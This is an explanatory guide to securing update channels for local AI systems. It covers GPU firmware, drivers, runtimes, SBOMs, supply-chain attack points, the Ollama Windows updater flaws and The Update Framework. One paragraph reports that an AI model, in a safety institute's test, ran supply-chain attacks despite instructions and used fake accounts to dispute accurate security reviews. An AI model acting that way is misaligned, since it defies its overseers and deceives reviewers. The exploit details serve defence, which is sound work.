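# Verifying vendor updates for local AI: model runtimes, drivers and firmware as untrusted components

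## What a local AI system runs and who supplies each part

Local AI means running an AI model on hardware that the user or their organisation controls, such as a laptop, a workstation with a graphics processor (GPU) or an on-site server. The user downloads a model file, and a program called a runtime loads it and computes its outputs. Well-known runtimes include llama.cpp, Ollama and vLLM. Microsoft's introduction to Windows ML, its framework for local models, gives the usual reasons for running models locally: the data stay private, answers come faster, there is no cloud bill, and the model works offline.

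All the software on a user's own machine may come from chip makers, operating-system companies, app developers and open-source projects. Here, "vendor" means any of these, whether or not they charge money. Many vendors also supply an update client, a program on the user's machine that finds, downloads and installs new releases, often without asking. Verifying vendor updates means finding out whether a release is genuine, who built it and from what, and how it behaves once it runs. To verify updates to a part, the user first has to know that the part is there.

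### One prompt on its way to the chip

Suppose an employee of a small law firm pastes a draft contract into a chat window and asks for a summary from a model that the firm runs on one server with an Nvidia GPU. The chat window sends the text to a gateway, a program that checks the user's identity, may log the request, and passes it to the runtime. The runtime, which has already loaded the model into memory, converts the text into numbers and calls the GPU maker's libraries (CUDA for Nvidia, ROCm for AMD), which contain the arithmetic routines. The libraries pass the work to the driver, which the operating system uses to control the GPU. Small processors on the card run their own firmware to set up the card and manage its resources. The GPU does the calculations, and the summary returns to the chat window through the same layers.

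At each of these stages, some software can read the contract. Encrypting the disk and the office network doesn't prevent this, because code and data must be in GPU memory as plaintext before the GPU can work on them (Gu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025, *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified*). The table runs from the bottom of the stack to the top.

| Layer | Usual supplier | How a new version arrives | Privileges |
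|---|---|---|---|
| Chip | Nvidia, AMD, Intel, Apple, Qualcomm | New hardware; small processor patches come with firmware or the operating system | Beneath all software |
| System firmware | PC or motherboard maker | The maker's tool, or the operating system's update service | Starts before the operating system; on many PCs a part keeps running beneath it |
| Server management controller | Server maker | An administrator's upload, often over the controller's own network port | A separate small computer, active even when the server is off |
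| GPU firmware | GPU maker | Partly inside the driver package, partly written to the card | The card's own processors |
| Kernel driver | GPU maker | Driver package, Windows Update or Linux distribution | The operating system's highest |
| Vendor libraries | GPU maker | With the driver, with the runtime, or through Windows Update | Those of the program that loads them |
| Runtime | Open-source project or app company | The app's update client, a package manager or a container image | Those of the account that starts it |
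| Gateway | Open-source project or software company | Package manager or container image | Those of its account, often with passwords and access keys |
| Model file | The model's developer, or someone who converted it | A download, mostly from a public model site | None of its own; the runtime reads it |

### What a bad version of each part could do

Updates hardly change the chip, so the risk begins in the layer above it, the system firmware. This firmware decides which operating system the machine starts and can alter it while it loads. A malicious version could read the contract from memory and would remain after a complete reinstallation of the operating system. The management controller lets administrators start, stop and reinstall a server remotely, and anyone who controls it can do the same. Gu and colleagues list it as one way an attacker could change a GPU's settings.

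GPU firmware is easier to overlook. On Nvidia cards, a GPU System Processor (GSP) can do set-up and management work that the driver used to do on the main processor, and this is the default on the Turing generation (2018) and later. According to NVIDIA's *Chapter 44. GSP Firmware*, the firmware comes as ordinary files with the driver, in a folder named after the driver's version, so updating the driver also replaces the firmware. Using an open-source driver doesn't avoid this. Phoronix's *NVIDIA Pushes 62MB Of GSP Binary Firmware Blobs Into Linux-Firmware.Git* reports that Nouveau, the community's driver for Nvidia cards, can load the same GSP firmware, which Nvidia extracted from its proprietary package. Malicious GSP firmware would run on the same card that processes the contract. It might also reach main memory, because a GPU can read and write that memory directly unless the operating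 system has set up the hardware to restrict this access.

Most local AI runs in the graphics card's ordinary mode, where a malicious kernel driver could easily read and change GPU memory because it has the operating system's privileges. Gu and colleagues write that in this mode, administrators of the host machine can freely read and change both the card's control registers and its memory, through address windows on the bus that connects the card to the computer. They compared this with confidential computing, a protected mode that Nvidia introduced with its Hopper data-centre chips. Their program read the whole register window of two H100 cards in about 4.2 million steps. In ordinary mode, 7.94% of the fields returned data, compared with 0.02%, or 1,042 fields, in protected mode. The team asked Nvidia to explain what the fields that still returned data were for.

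Vendor libraries load into the runtime's own process and can read whatever it reads. They can also change the model's answers by returning slightly wrong matrix products, even when the runtime and the model file are unchanged.

A malicious runtime's access depends on the account it runs under. If someone starts it from their normal login, it can usually open their other documents too. Ollama's standard Linux installer limits this access by creating a separate account for the runtime. A malicious gateway would have less access to any one machine, but it would receive prompts from more people and could secretly send copies elsewhere. The model file is data and should do nothing by itself, but a tampered model could leave out the penalty clause when summarising a contract, and a malformed file can trigger a flaw in the runtime that opens it.

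### Hashes, keys and signatures

Most of the checks on these parts use a few cryptographic tools, and a toy example shows how they fit together. A hash is a short value computed from a file. For a file that contains only the word *hello*, we can compute a simple hash by numbering the letters by their place in the alphabet, adding the numbers (8 + 5 + 12 + 12 + 15 = 52) and keeping the remainder after dividing by 33, which is 19.

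The vendor who publishes this file has a secret key, here the number 7, and has told the world the matching public key, here the pair 3 and 33. To sign the file, the vendor raises the hash to the power of the secret key and again keeps the remainder:

19⁷ mod 33 = 13

The 13 is the signature, and it travels with the file. Anyone can check it with the public key alone:

13³ mod 33 = 2197 mod 33 = 19

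That matches the hash of the received file, so someone with the secret key approved this file. If an attacker changes the word to *hallo* in transit, the hash becomes 15 and the check fails. The attacker would need the secret key, 7, to make a valid signature for the changed file.

This is a simplified version of RSA signing, with two weaknesses that the real scheme avoids. First, the word *olleh* also hashes to 19, so the signature would match the wrong file. SHA-256, the hash in common use, produces 256-bit values, and nobody has published two files that share one. Changing *hello* to *Hello* changes the start of its output from 2cf24dba to 185f8db3. Second, anyone can factor 33 into 3 × 11 and use that to work out the 7, whereas the corresponding number in a real RSA key usually has more than 600 digits.

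A signature check is only as reliable as the public key it uses. An attacker who can substitute their own key can produce signatures that pass. To prevent this, a third party called a certificate authority can sign a certificate stating that a certain public key belongs to a certain organisation. Operating systems come with a list of accepted authorities, so users also have to rely on the operating-system vendor.

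Nvidia's H100 goes through several such checks when it starts. As Gu and colleagues reconstruct it, code fixed in the silicon checks the firmware of a first security processor. The driver then passes that processor the GSP firmware along with its hash, public key and signature, and the processor verifies these before it lets the GSP start. The GSP then starts another security engine. They could only guess how it checks that engine's firmware, because Nvidia publishes little and they had to work partly from patents and a developer forum. These checks keep out firmware that Nvidia hasn't signed, but they give the card's owner no say over what Nvidia signs.

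Gu and colleagues note that firmware with a valid signature can still contain flaws or be a version the vendor has since revoked. The design therefore adds device attestation, a signed report from the hardware about what it is running.

The trusted computing base of a system is the set of parts that must all behave correctly for some promise to hold. "Trusted" here means relied upon, with or without good reason. For the promise that the contract never leaves the firm, the set includes the parts in nearly every row of the table.

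### What "untrusted" means

An untrusted component is one that the user doesn't accept on the supplier's word alone. The user either checks it first or confines it so that a bad version can do only limited harm. Even users of an honest vendor can receive a bad update if a thief steals the vendor's signing key, an intruder gets into its build server, or a programmer makes a mistake.

Confidential computing on the H100 uses both responses, since its designers treat the computer around the GPU, including its administrators, as untrusted. They assume an attacker may try to load altered firmware onto the card, so the card checks firmware signatures. They also assume the attacker can listen on the bus, so the card blocks outside access to most of its memory (90%, for instance), and data cross only in encrypted form through a shared buffer. The confinement isn't perfect, because Gu and colleagues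 found that messages between the driver and the GSP carried readable headers, from which an observer could sometimes infer the command type with high accuracy.

How far the user can choose between checking a component and confining it depends on the layer. A runtime can run in a locked-down account with no network access. The user can't confine firmware that starts before the operating system, so checking is almost the only option for the bottom rows of the table.

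### Requests coming in, code going out to fetch more

A local AI system has both inbound and outbound network traffic. Inbound traffic consists of requests that other programs send to the runtime. According to Ollama's *FAQ*, Ollama by default accepts these only at the address 127.0.0.1, which other computers cannot reach. Owners often change this setting to share one GPU, and *Three Ollama CVEs in One Week* (Hartmann, 2026) cites scans that found roughly 300,000 Ollama servers reachable without a login. Outbound traffic consists of connections that the machine opens itself, including those the update client uses to check for a new release and download it.

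The privacy case for local AI, like the vendors' assurances, concerns where prompts go. Ollama states that it doesn't see the prompts of people who run models locally. *Offline Operation*, from the popular desktop app LM Studio, states that nothing a user types into a chat with a local model leaves the device. If both statements are true, a contract pasted into a local chat stays on the device. But LM Studio checks over the network for a newer version each time it opens, and it may then receive a program that will handle the next contract. The assurance covers only the current release, and the next one could come from the vendor or from anyone who can impersonate the vendor.

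Hartmann, who co-founded the security company Mondoo, concludes that restricting the runtime to 127.0.0.1 blocks inbound attacks but does not protect the updater. CERT Polska (2026) had just warned that Ollama for Windows did not verify the updates it downloaded. A user can also block outbound connections, and LM Studio, for example, works offline once the models are in place. However, the user then stops receiving fixes for known flaws.

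### Three automatic channels in late 2026

On Windows, the chip makers' code can come through Microsoft. Windows ML relies on execution providers, which are libraries that run a model's operations on one maker's hardware. Microsoft lists five for download, two from AMD and one each from Nvidia, Intel and Qualcomm. According to Microsoft, an app can download all the providers that suit the machine with a single function call. Windows Update then installs newer versions, which the app cannot install itself. Microsoft lists 24 provider updates for the two main editions of Windows 11, released on seven dates between September 2025 and April 2026.

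Microsoft classes these provider updates as optional previews, but in *KB5096136*, its notice for one AMD update, it tells users that Windows will download and install the new version automatically. It is safer to assume that they will install without the user asking; the update history in Windows Settings lists them. Microsoft also warns that a machine with Windows updates paused can't download providers, so a user can't pause other updates and still get one. Updates can also cause problems without being malicious. UL Benchmarks, a maker of performance tests, found that one version of Nvidia's provider crashed on an image-enlarging model, and a version released on 29 July 2026 fixed the crash.

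LM Studio packages its runtimes separately from the app, so it can replace them without a full app update. LM Studio (2025) made these runtime packs update automatically by default, though users can turn this off and are notified after each change. LM Studio's *Changelog* for Bionic, a newer app whose local models use the LM Studio runtime, lists thirteen llama.cpp packs, from 2.43.0 to 2.83.0, over about two months to late November 2026. It also records a new engine for Macs from another company, Inco AI, so users of one app now depend on several suppliers. A November entry fixes automatic downloads of runtime updates that didn't suit the machine. Jan, another desktop app, can also update its llama.cpp engine automatically, which Jan's *Local AI Engine (llama.cpp)* recommends for compatibility with new models.

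Accounts differ on how much users notice when Ollama updates. Ollama tells macOS and Windows users that the app downloads updates automatically and that they then click "Restart to update". OSV, a public database of software flaws, describes the Windows updates as silent. Both may be right, because Ollama can also update without a click. *Unpatched flaws turn Ollama’s auto-updater into a persistent RCE vector, researchers say* (Help Net Security, 2026) cites researchers who describe a routine that upgrades Ollama when it starts at login, as it does by default. Users who never click therefore probably get the new release at their next login. The researchers add that automatic updating is on unless the user turns it off. Since version 0.17.1, Hartmann notes, a switch in the app's settings stops the downloads, though the app still checks for updates. On Linux, Ollama updates only when someone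 runs the install script again.

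## Listing the components and the ways an update can be attacked

### An inventory for one workstation

The table below shows a possible inventory for a workstation with Ubuntu Linux, one Nvidia card, Ollama as the runtime, and Open WebUI, a popular chat interface, as the gateway. The version numbers are only examples.

| Component | Version | Vendor | Update channel | Privileges | Check available |
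|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System firmware | 2.14 | Motherboard maker | Maker's website or Linux's firmware update service | Starts before the operating system | On most boards, the old firmware checks the new one's signature |
| Firmware stored on the graphics card | 96.04 | Nvidia, through the card maker | Card maker's tool, rarely | The card's own processors | The card checks Nvidia's signature |
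| Linux kernel | 6.8.0 | Canonical (Ubuntu) | Ubuntu's package manager | The operating system's highest | Canonical's signature on the package list |
| Nvidia driver, with GSP firmware | 580.95 | Nvidia, packaged by Canonical | Ubuntu's package manager | The operating system's highest | Canonical's signature; the card checks the GSP firmware separately |
| CUDA libraries | 12.8 | Nvidia | Inside the Ollama download | Those of Ollama | Only the hash of the whole download |
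| Ollama | 0.17.1 | Ollama | Owner runs the install script again | Its own limited account | Hash published beside the release |
| Open WebUI | 0.8.2 | Open WebUI project | New container image | Its container; holds passwords and access keys | Hash of the image |
| Model file | None | Model developer, or whoever converted it | Manual download | None; Ollama reads it | Hash on the download page |

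Most of the version column takes a few minutes to fill in. Nvidia's `nvidia-smi -q` command prints the versions of the driver, the GSP firmware and the card's stored firmware, and `ollama --version` prints the runtime's version. The CUDA row is easy to miss. Ollama includes its own copy of the CUDA libraries, so a machine can hold two different versions, and updating the copy installed through Ubuntu doesn't change Ollama's.

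A program reports its own version number, so a tampered copy of Ollama could still print 0.17.1. It is therefore worth recording the SHA-256 hash of each downloaded file as well. For a model file, the hash is often the only precise identifier.

The last two columns show where to focus effort. On this machine, Ollama, Open WebUI and the model file have the weakest checks, because the owner compares each download with a hash that usually comes from the same site. They also change most often.

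### Bills of materials

The Ollama row covers one program, but it contains many libraries that the owner can't see from outside. A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a machine-readable list of such components, usually supplied by the vendor. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, published the current general guidance, *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)*, in July 2026 with agencies from thirteen other countries.

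It asks for 17 data fields. Nine describe the list, including its author, date, signature and the tool that made it. The other eight describe each component: name, version, producer, identifiers, licence, dependencies, hash and hash algorithm. The two hash fields are new. A list could meet the previous edition of the standard, from 2021, without a hash to tie each name to a particular file.

CISA also wants a new SBOM with every release, including the components inside components. Where information is missing, its author should state whether it is unknown or withheld. SBOMs are mainly used to track known flaws. When someone reports a flaw in a library, an organisation can search its SBOMs for that library instead of asking every vendor.

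An SBOM may leave out files that aren't code, however. On a strict reading, that would let a vendor omit the model file.

Guidance written for AI fills this gap. BSI's *A shared G7 Vision on Software Bill of Materials for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) set out the idea, and the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published a list of minimum elements in May 2026. Its seven groups of fields cover the bill of materials itself, the whole system, models, datasets, infrastructure, security and performance. The 13 fields for models include a hash of the weights, the model's producer, how the model was trained and which earlier model it came from.

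Only two fields cover infrastructure. One is for all the software needed to run the system, from firmware to runtimes, and the other links to a separate hardware list. Most of the first seven rows of the workstation table would share a single field. Neither document has a field for the update channel or for privileges, so owners have to add those columns themselves.

Both documents are voluntary. *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026), from the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI, says the AI guidance is expected to change as the technology does. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act does require manufacturers to include an SBOM in a product's technical documentation, but that doesn't make the SBOM public.

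A complete SBOM still doesn't prove that the parts are genuine. Suppose an intruder on a runtime's build server adds a few lines that copy every prompt to another computer. The server builds the altered program, computes its hash, writes the SBOM and signs it. A user who checks the download finds that the name, version, hash and signature all match, because the SBOM accurately describes the malicious file.

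According to CISA's guidance, the author's signature shows that the list arrived as its author made it, but checking that the list is accurate and complete takes other methods. One of the 17 fields helps a little by recording whether the author made the list before, during or after the build. A list made from the source code can't include something that an intruder added during the build, but a scan of the finished program might find it. SBOMs are therefore better for finding known flaws in software that nobody has tampered with than for detecting an attack.

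### Research on how attackers get in

Most of what researchers know about these attacks comes from open-source packages. In *Backstabber's Knife Collection*, Ohm, Plate and colleagues (2020) studied 174 malicious packages. Attackers had placed them on npm, PyPI and RubyGems, the public package sites for JavaScript, Python and Ruby, between November 2015 and November 2019. The team found the packages through a vulnerability database, security advisories and research blogs. The sites had usually deleted the code by then, so the team looked for it in old mirrors and archives, and analysed each package by hand.

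They drew two attack trees from these cases and from attacks that others had described. An attack tree puts the attacker's goal at the top and the ways to reach it on the branches below. One tree covers getting malicious code into a package, and the other covers getting it to run. They acknowledge that the trees leave out attacks that nobody has observed or described. The sample also leaves out malicious packages that nobody caught.

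*Taxonomy of Attacks on Open-Source Software Supply Chains* (Ladisa, Plate and colleagues, 2022) classifies attacks at every stage from code contributions to package distribution. Ladisa, Plate and colleagues asked 17 experts and 134 software developers whether the taxonomy was correct, comprehensive and understandable, and the answers were positive. The follow-up, *Journey to the Center of Software Supply Chain Attacks* (2023), presents a free online tool for exploring the taxonomy, along with four examples of its use in industry. The survey is good evidence that practitioners recognise these attacks, but it doesn't measure how often each one happens.

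SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is an industry framework for protecting software builds. Its *Supply chain threats* sorts threats under nine letters, A to I, along the path from developer to user, with real incidents as examples. The framework doesn't cover all of these threats. It provides no protection against careless use, such as leaving a default password in place, and no direct protection against choosing a package with a misleading name.

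### Seven places to attack a release

The seven points below follow the same path, but list the signing key and the update client separately because a local AI user depends heavily on both. An attacker needs to compromise only one of them. Most checks compare a file with an earlier record of what it should be, so they can reveal only changes made after that record was created. A signature, for instance, can't reveal changes made before signing.

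**Source code.** The attacker needs permission to change the project's code, or must persuade someone who has it. They can steal a maintainer's password, submit a useful-looking fix that contains harmful code, or sometimes just ask for control of the project. Ohm and colleagues describe event-stream, an npm package with about 1.5 million downloads a week, whose original developer handed it over to the alleged attacker on request. Code review is the main check at this point. Later checks pass because the project itself builds and signs the bad code.

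The attacker may also be an AI agent. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that in tests by the UK AI Security Institute, GPT-6 Astra completed a supply-chain attack in 29.2% of its runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in only 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 never did. Among other methods, Astra used fake accounts to dispute accurate security reviews. The tests took place in a simulation with the model's cyber safeguards switched off, and the institute warns that the model may have behaved differently because it noticed signs of the simulation.

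**Dependencies** are the outside packages a project needs. An attacker has to control only one of them, and because dependencies have dependencies of their own, it may be one the project's developers have never heard of. SLSA notes that each dependency faces the full set of threats, A to I. An attacker can take over an existing package, publish one under a very similar name, or claim a name that its former owner has given up. In many of the attacks Ohm and colleagues recorded, the malicious code was in an install script and ran as soon as someone installed the package.

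A project can accept only dependencies with particular hashes, so that a file swapped later is rejected. Comparing the SBOMs of two releases also reveals new or changed packages. Neither method helps if the accepted version was already malicious.

**Build system.** The attacker must control something the build uses, such as the compiler, a plug-in or a store of downloaded packages. Ohm and colleagues explain that when projects share a build server, an attacker can run a build of their own project to plant a file in the shared store. The target's next build can then pick up that file, even though the published source code is clean.

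Two checks can detect this. If a build is reproducible, anyone who repeats it from the same source should get exactly the same file, so a difference is a warning. The other check uses a provenance statement, a signed record of which system built a file, from which source and how. In SLSA's example, someone copies the official code, changes it and requests a build, and the user's check rejects the result because the statement names the wrong source. But an intruder who fully controls the build system may be able to make it sign a false statement.

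**Signing key.** An attacker who has the vendor's secret key, or access to the machine that signs with it, can create any file they like and make it pass the signature check. A transparency log, which is a public record that people can add to but can't delete from unnoticed, can expose this. If the update client accepts only signatures that appear in the log, the attacker has to leave an entry there, which the vendor can recognize as one it didn't make. This works only if someone monitors the log.

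**Distribution server.** The attacker must control the download site, a mirror of it, or the network connection to it. SLSA's example is a researcher who ran mirrors of several popular package sites and could have served malicious packages from them. A signature check detects a changed file if the user got the public key from somewhere else. A hash on the same page as the download doesn't, because whoever replaces the file can replace the hash too.

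The attacker can also serve an unmodified old release with a known flaw. The vendor's signature on that release is genuine, so the update client also needs to check that the release is current.

**Update client.** A flaw in this program may let an attacker skip the vendor's protections. Ollama for Windows, for example, didn't verify its downloads. The attacker still has to get a malicious file to the client, for instance by controlling the network connection. The user can't rely on the client to report its own failure, and so needs a separate check, such as verifying the signature with another program before installing.

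**Installed machine.** An attacker with administrator rights on the machine can replace the file after it has passed every check. To detect this, the owner has to measure the installed software again and compare the result with a reference value, the measurement a correct copy should give. The attacker can also tamper with the measuring program, so some checks rely on separate hardware.

### What the studies of AI software add

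A genuine release can be dangerous even if no attacker has interfered at any of these seven points. Ohm and colleagues distinguish malicious packages from vulnerable ones, which contain a developer's mistake, and note that the code in both can look identical. Their sample consists of malicious packages, while the studies of AI software mainly count mistakes.

*A First Look at Bugs in LLM Inference Engines* (2025) examined five programs that run language models: llama.cpp, vLLM, DeepSpeed, MLC-LLM and TensorRT-LLM. According to *Beyond Microservices* (2026), the study identified 929 bugs with 28 types of cause. More than 35% caused no crash but had other symptoms, such as wrong outputs or a program that stopped responding. *Beyond Microservices* also cites an analysis of vLLM and Hugging Face's Transformers library, which found that existing tests had missed most of the bugs. The bugs were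 of all kinds, and only some would help an attacker.

Two other studies looked at security flaws. *Unveiling Large Language Model Supply Chain* (2025) automatically collected AI-related packages from PyPI and npm and mapped their dependencies. It found 180 distinct vulnerabilities that directly affected packages on this map, and traced how they could spread to others. *Demystifying LLM Supply Chain Vulnerabilities in the Wild* (2025) analysed 529 reported vulnerabilities across 77 projects. These figures depend partly on where the researchers looked and what people had reported, so they don't show that AI software has more flaws than other software. They also mostly concern open-source code, whereas much of the driver and firmware code on the workstation is closed.

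People often give four reasons why AI deployments need special treatment, and the research supports them unevenly. The first is that model files are huge and opaque. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) asserts this without measuring it. Size is a minor problem, since an ordinary computer can hash a file of several gigabytes in well under a minute. Opacity matters more, because a reviewer can read a changed line of code but can't tell what billions of numerical weights will do. The survey also notes that an adapter, a small add-on file, can change a model's behaviour while the main weights stay the same. The inventory therefore needs a separate row for each adapter.

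GPU software is privileged, but none of these studies tests whether its privileges make AI systems riskier. A graphics driver has the same access to the operating system on a gaming PC. The difference with local AI is the data on the graphics card, which may include a client's contract.

Concentrated credentials are a stronger concern for gateways, because one gateway may hold the access keys for several paid AI services as well as its users' passwords, and a single bad release could expose them all. Attackers have compromised releases of LiteLLM, a widely used gateway. None of these studies counts how many keys gateways typically hold.

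The studies don't compare release rates with those of other software, but LM Studio's changelog gives a better idea of the workload. It lists thirteen llama.cpp packs in about two months, so an owner checking every one would have had to examine a new pack roughly every five days.

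## Checking that the updater accepts only genuine and current releases

Before installing a release, an update client must check that the file comes from the expected publisher, that nobody has changed it since, and that it is the newest release rather than an old one with known flaws. If the release consists of several files, the client must also check that they belong together. Finally, it must make sure it will write the file only where it should, because an operating system automatically runs any program it finds in certain folders.

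HTTPS gives only limited assurance that an update is genuine and current. When a client connects, the server presents a certificate, and the client checks that an accepted certificate authority issued it for that web address. HTTPS therefore confirms which site the client has reached and prevents anyone on the way from altering the data, but it doesn't show how the file got onto the site. If an intruder has replaced the file on the server, HTTPS delivers the replacement intact, and it delivers last year's release as securely as today's. Some companies also install their own certificate authority on every computer so that a proxy can inspect encrypted traffic, which lets whoever controls the proxy impersonate almost any site.

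### How Ollama for Windows accepted any file

Until May 2026, the Windows version of Ollama relied on the connection alone to ensure that updates were genuine. Researchers at the security company Striga noticed this while auditing the code and found two flaws, now listed in CVE, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities.

The first, CVE-2026-42248, was in the function that should have verified each download. Help Net Security reports that the updater called this function, but on Windows it did nothing and returned no error. On macOS the same step properly checked the program's code signature. Someone who tested only the Mac version, or who saw the call in the source code and read no further, would have thought that Ollama verified its updates on both systems.

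The second, CVE-2026-42249, let a malicious server influence where the updater saved the installer. Ollama kept each download in a staging folder before installing it, in a subfolder named after the file's ETag. An ETag is a label that a web server attaches to a file so that clients can tell when the file has changed. In a file path, `..` means "one folder up", and the updater didn't check the label for such sequences. A malicious server could therefore send a label that led out of the staging folder and into any other folder the user could write to. These include the Windows Startup folder, and Windows runs the programs in it each time the user logs in.

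If the missing signature check were the only flaw, a malicious installer would land in the staging folder, and Ollama would run it at the next start without checking it. The Hacker News notes that the next genuine update would overwrite it. If the path flaw were the only one, the file would reach the Startup folder, but it would then fail the signature check and the updater would delete it. With both flaws, the file reached the Startup folder and stayed there, because the clean-up code ran only after a failed check. Windows gave no warning because the file lacked the tag that marks downloads from the internet.

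For this reason the researchers call the combination persistent, but not the first flaw alone. The difference is smaller than it sounds, because a malicious installer that runs even once has the user's privileges and can copy itself into the Startup folder.

To exploit either flaw, an attacker had to control the response the update client received. Bartłomiej Dmitruk, Striga's co-founder, told Help Net Security that an attacker could do this in three ways. They could break into Ollama's update servers, use existing access to the victim's machine to send the client to another server (for instance, by setting the `OLLAMA_UPDATE_URL` variable), or intercept the network connection with a forged certificate.

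Hartmann makes interception sound easier than Dmitruk does, listing hostile Wi-Fi or tampering with DNS, the system that turns web addresses into network addresses, as sufficient. Dmitruk's account is more convincing, because Ollama's documentation for an earlier version of the updater gives an HTTPS address, which the client contacted once an hour. A hotel network that only redirected this request would fail the certificate check. The encryption therefore provided some protection, but the updater had no other.

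*CVE-2026-42248 Detail* and *CVE-2026-42249 Detail*, from the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), rate both flaws 7.7 out of 10 for severity. The score came from CERT Polska, Poland's computer emergency response team, and assumes an attacker on the same or a neighbouring network. That assumption fits the Wi-Fi case, but the score understates the risk from the first of Dmitruk's three routes, because an intruder on the update servers could have reached every Windows user who had automatic updates on, wherever they were.

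### From the report to the fix

Striga reported both flaws to Ollama on 27 January 2026. According to Dmitruk, nobody replied from the project's security address, and a maintainer he contacted directly acknowledged the message once and then stopped replying. CERT Polska took over coordination after about five weeks and published its advisory on 29 April, just after the usual 90-day waiting period ended. No fix was available at that point. Ollama merged a fix into its main code on 11 May, 104 days after the report.

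A merged fix doesn't protect anyone until it is in a release. Hartmann, writing the next day, found no release that contained it. The first to include it was v0.23.3. Iron Bank's *Update dependency ollama/ollama to v0.24.0*, which reproduces Ollama's release notes in a US Defense Department software repository, lists the change for that version as "app: harden update flows". The line doesn't mention a security flaw or a CVE number, so a user skimming the notes had little reason to update quickly.

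Hartmann read the change itself and reports that the Windows updater now verifies the signature with the operating system's own function, then reads the signer's certificate and requires the organisation's name to be exactly "Ollama Inc." Without the name check, an attacker could sign a malicious installer with their own valid certificate. The updater also rejects file names that contain folder separators or `..`, and it replaces the server's label with the label's SHA-256 hash, which contains only digits and letters and so can't direct the path to another folder. Finally, it checks that the finished path is still inside the staging folder.

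Sources disagree about which versions are vulnerable, mostly because each stopped checking at a different point. CERT Polska (2026) lists 0.12.10 to 0.17.5 and warns that other versions might be affected. Dmitruk said the team had tested only 0.15.1 from start to finish. Striga then searched the code of every release for four signs of the flaws and found all four in each release from 0.12.10 through 0.22.0. Hartmann extends the range to 0.23.2, the last release before the fix, and 0.12.10 to 0.23.2 is the range to use.

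The vulnerability databases still do not list later releases as affected. The CVE Program's *CVE-2026-42249* (2026) gives the status of versions outside the tested range as "unknown". CERT Polska's entry in the OSV database for the other flaw, last modified in August 2026, lists affected versions only up to 0.17.5 and gives no fixed version. A scanner that relies on that entry would flag 0.17.5 and pass 0.20.0, which has the same flaws.

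While there was no fix, the main advice was to turn off automatic downloads in the app's settings (0.17.1 and later). Dmitruk and Hartmann disagree on whether the app still checks for updates after that, but by both accounts the vulnerable code doesn't run.

Hartmann suggests a firewall rule that blocks `ollama app.exe`, the system tray program, on machines that are too old to have the switch or whose users might turn it back on. The rule blocks the updater because it runs inside that program, but models still run and the command line can still download new ones. Dmitruk also advises deleting Ollama's shortcut from the Startup folder, which prevents a file already in the staging folder from running at login.

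A machine that still has an affected version shouldn't use its own update client to get the fix, because that download would go through the broken check. It is safer to download the installer in a browser and look at its signature in the Windows file properties before running it. The owner should also look through the Startup folder, because the fix doesn't delete a file that an attacker has already put there.

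### The Update Framework

A publisher's signature shows where a file comes from and that it is intact, but not that it is current or belongs with the other files in the update. The Update Framework (TUF), an open specification for update systems, covers these points as well and assumes that attackers will sometimes steal keys.

Much of the design responds to attacks in which every file is genuine. In a rollback attack, the attacker gets a machine to accept an old release with known flaws. In a freeze attack, the attacker hides new releases from the machine, so it stays on the one it has. A mix-and-match attack, as an early specification from The Update Framework defines it, gets the machine to use a combination of metadata (signed information about the files, such as their names and hashes) that never existed together on the server. The machine might then install a new runtime with an old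 GPU library, for example.

TUF divides signing among four roles. Suppose a small project publishes a runtime called Heron and has chosen the following settings.

| Role | What it signs | Signatures needed | Expires after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root | The public keys of all four roles, and how many of them must sign | 3 of 5, keys kept offline | 1 year |
| Targets | The list of release files, with the length and hash of each | 2 of 3, keys kept offline | 3 months |
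| Snapshot | The version number and hash of every targets list | 1, key on the server | 1 week |
| Timestamp | The version number and hash of the current snapshot | 1, key on the server | 1 day |

The number of signatures needed is called the threshold. If each targets key had a 5% chance of being stolen in a year, independently of the others, the chance of losing at least two of the three would be

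3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ = 0.00725

or about 0.7%, roughly a seventh of the risk with a single key. The benefit disappears if the three key holders store their keys in the same password manager, because one theft then takes all of them.

A role can also delegate. Heron's GPU library comes from a separate team, so the targets role lets that team sign its own list, which also needs two signatures. The snapshot covers both lists.

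The expiry dates protect against freezing. The Update Framework's *Roles and metadata* explains that every signed metadata file includes an expiry date so that clients can detect outdated metadata. Heron's server signs a new timestamp every day, even when nothing has changed, so if an attacker keeps replaying yesterday's timestamp, it soon expires. An early client specification from The Update Framework requires the update to end with an error at that point, so the user at least learns that something is wrong.

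To guard against rollback, the client records the highest version number it has accepted for each metadata file and rejects anything lower. These records must survive restarts, so one client written in Rust requires a persistent folder for them, according to its documentation on Docs.rs. A freshly installed client has no recorded versions and has to rely on expiry dates alone.

Suppose a user's machine last updated Heron when snapshot 57 was current. That snapshot listed version 41 of the program list and version 12 of the library list. Today the server has snapshot 58, with versions 42 and 13. According to *package updater*, the documentation for a Go client library, the client handles the root metadata first, then the timestamp, snapshot and targets metadata.

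1. It starts from the root file that came with the software and asks the server for the next version. A new root file needs three signatures from the old root keys and three from the new ones. The client repeats this until there is no newer version, then checks that the last one hasn't expired.
2. It downloads the timestamp and checks its signature and expiry date. Neither the timestamp's own version number nor that of the snapshot it points to may be lower than before.
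3. It downloads snapshot 58 and compares it with the hash in the timestamp. It checks the signature and the expiry date, and also that no list has disappeared or gone back to a lower version.
4. It downloads program list 42 and library list 13, and checks both against the snapshot. Each needs two valid signatures and an expiry date that is still in the future.
5. It downloads the program and the library, stopping if a file exceeds its listed length, and compares their hashes with the lists. Only then does it install them.

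The length limit in the last step prevents what the specification from The Update Framework calls an endless data attack, in which a server keeps sending data until the disk is full. Someone who can intercept the connection can still block all updates, so the client has to detect when it can't update. An attacker who can set the client's clock back can also make expired metadata look valid.

### What stolen keys are worth

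An attacker who controls the Heron user's network connection but has no keys can hide a new release for at most a day by replaying the latest timestamp they have seen.

An attacker with the timestamp key can sign a fresh timestamp every day that points to the same old snapshot. This extends the freeze until that snapshot expires, which takes up to a week. The attacker can't forge a new snapshot or change any file.

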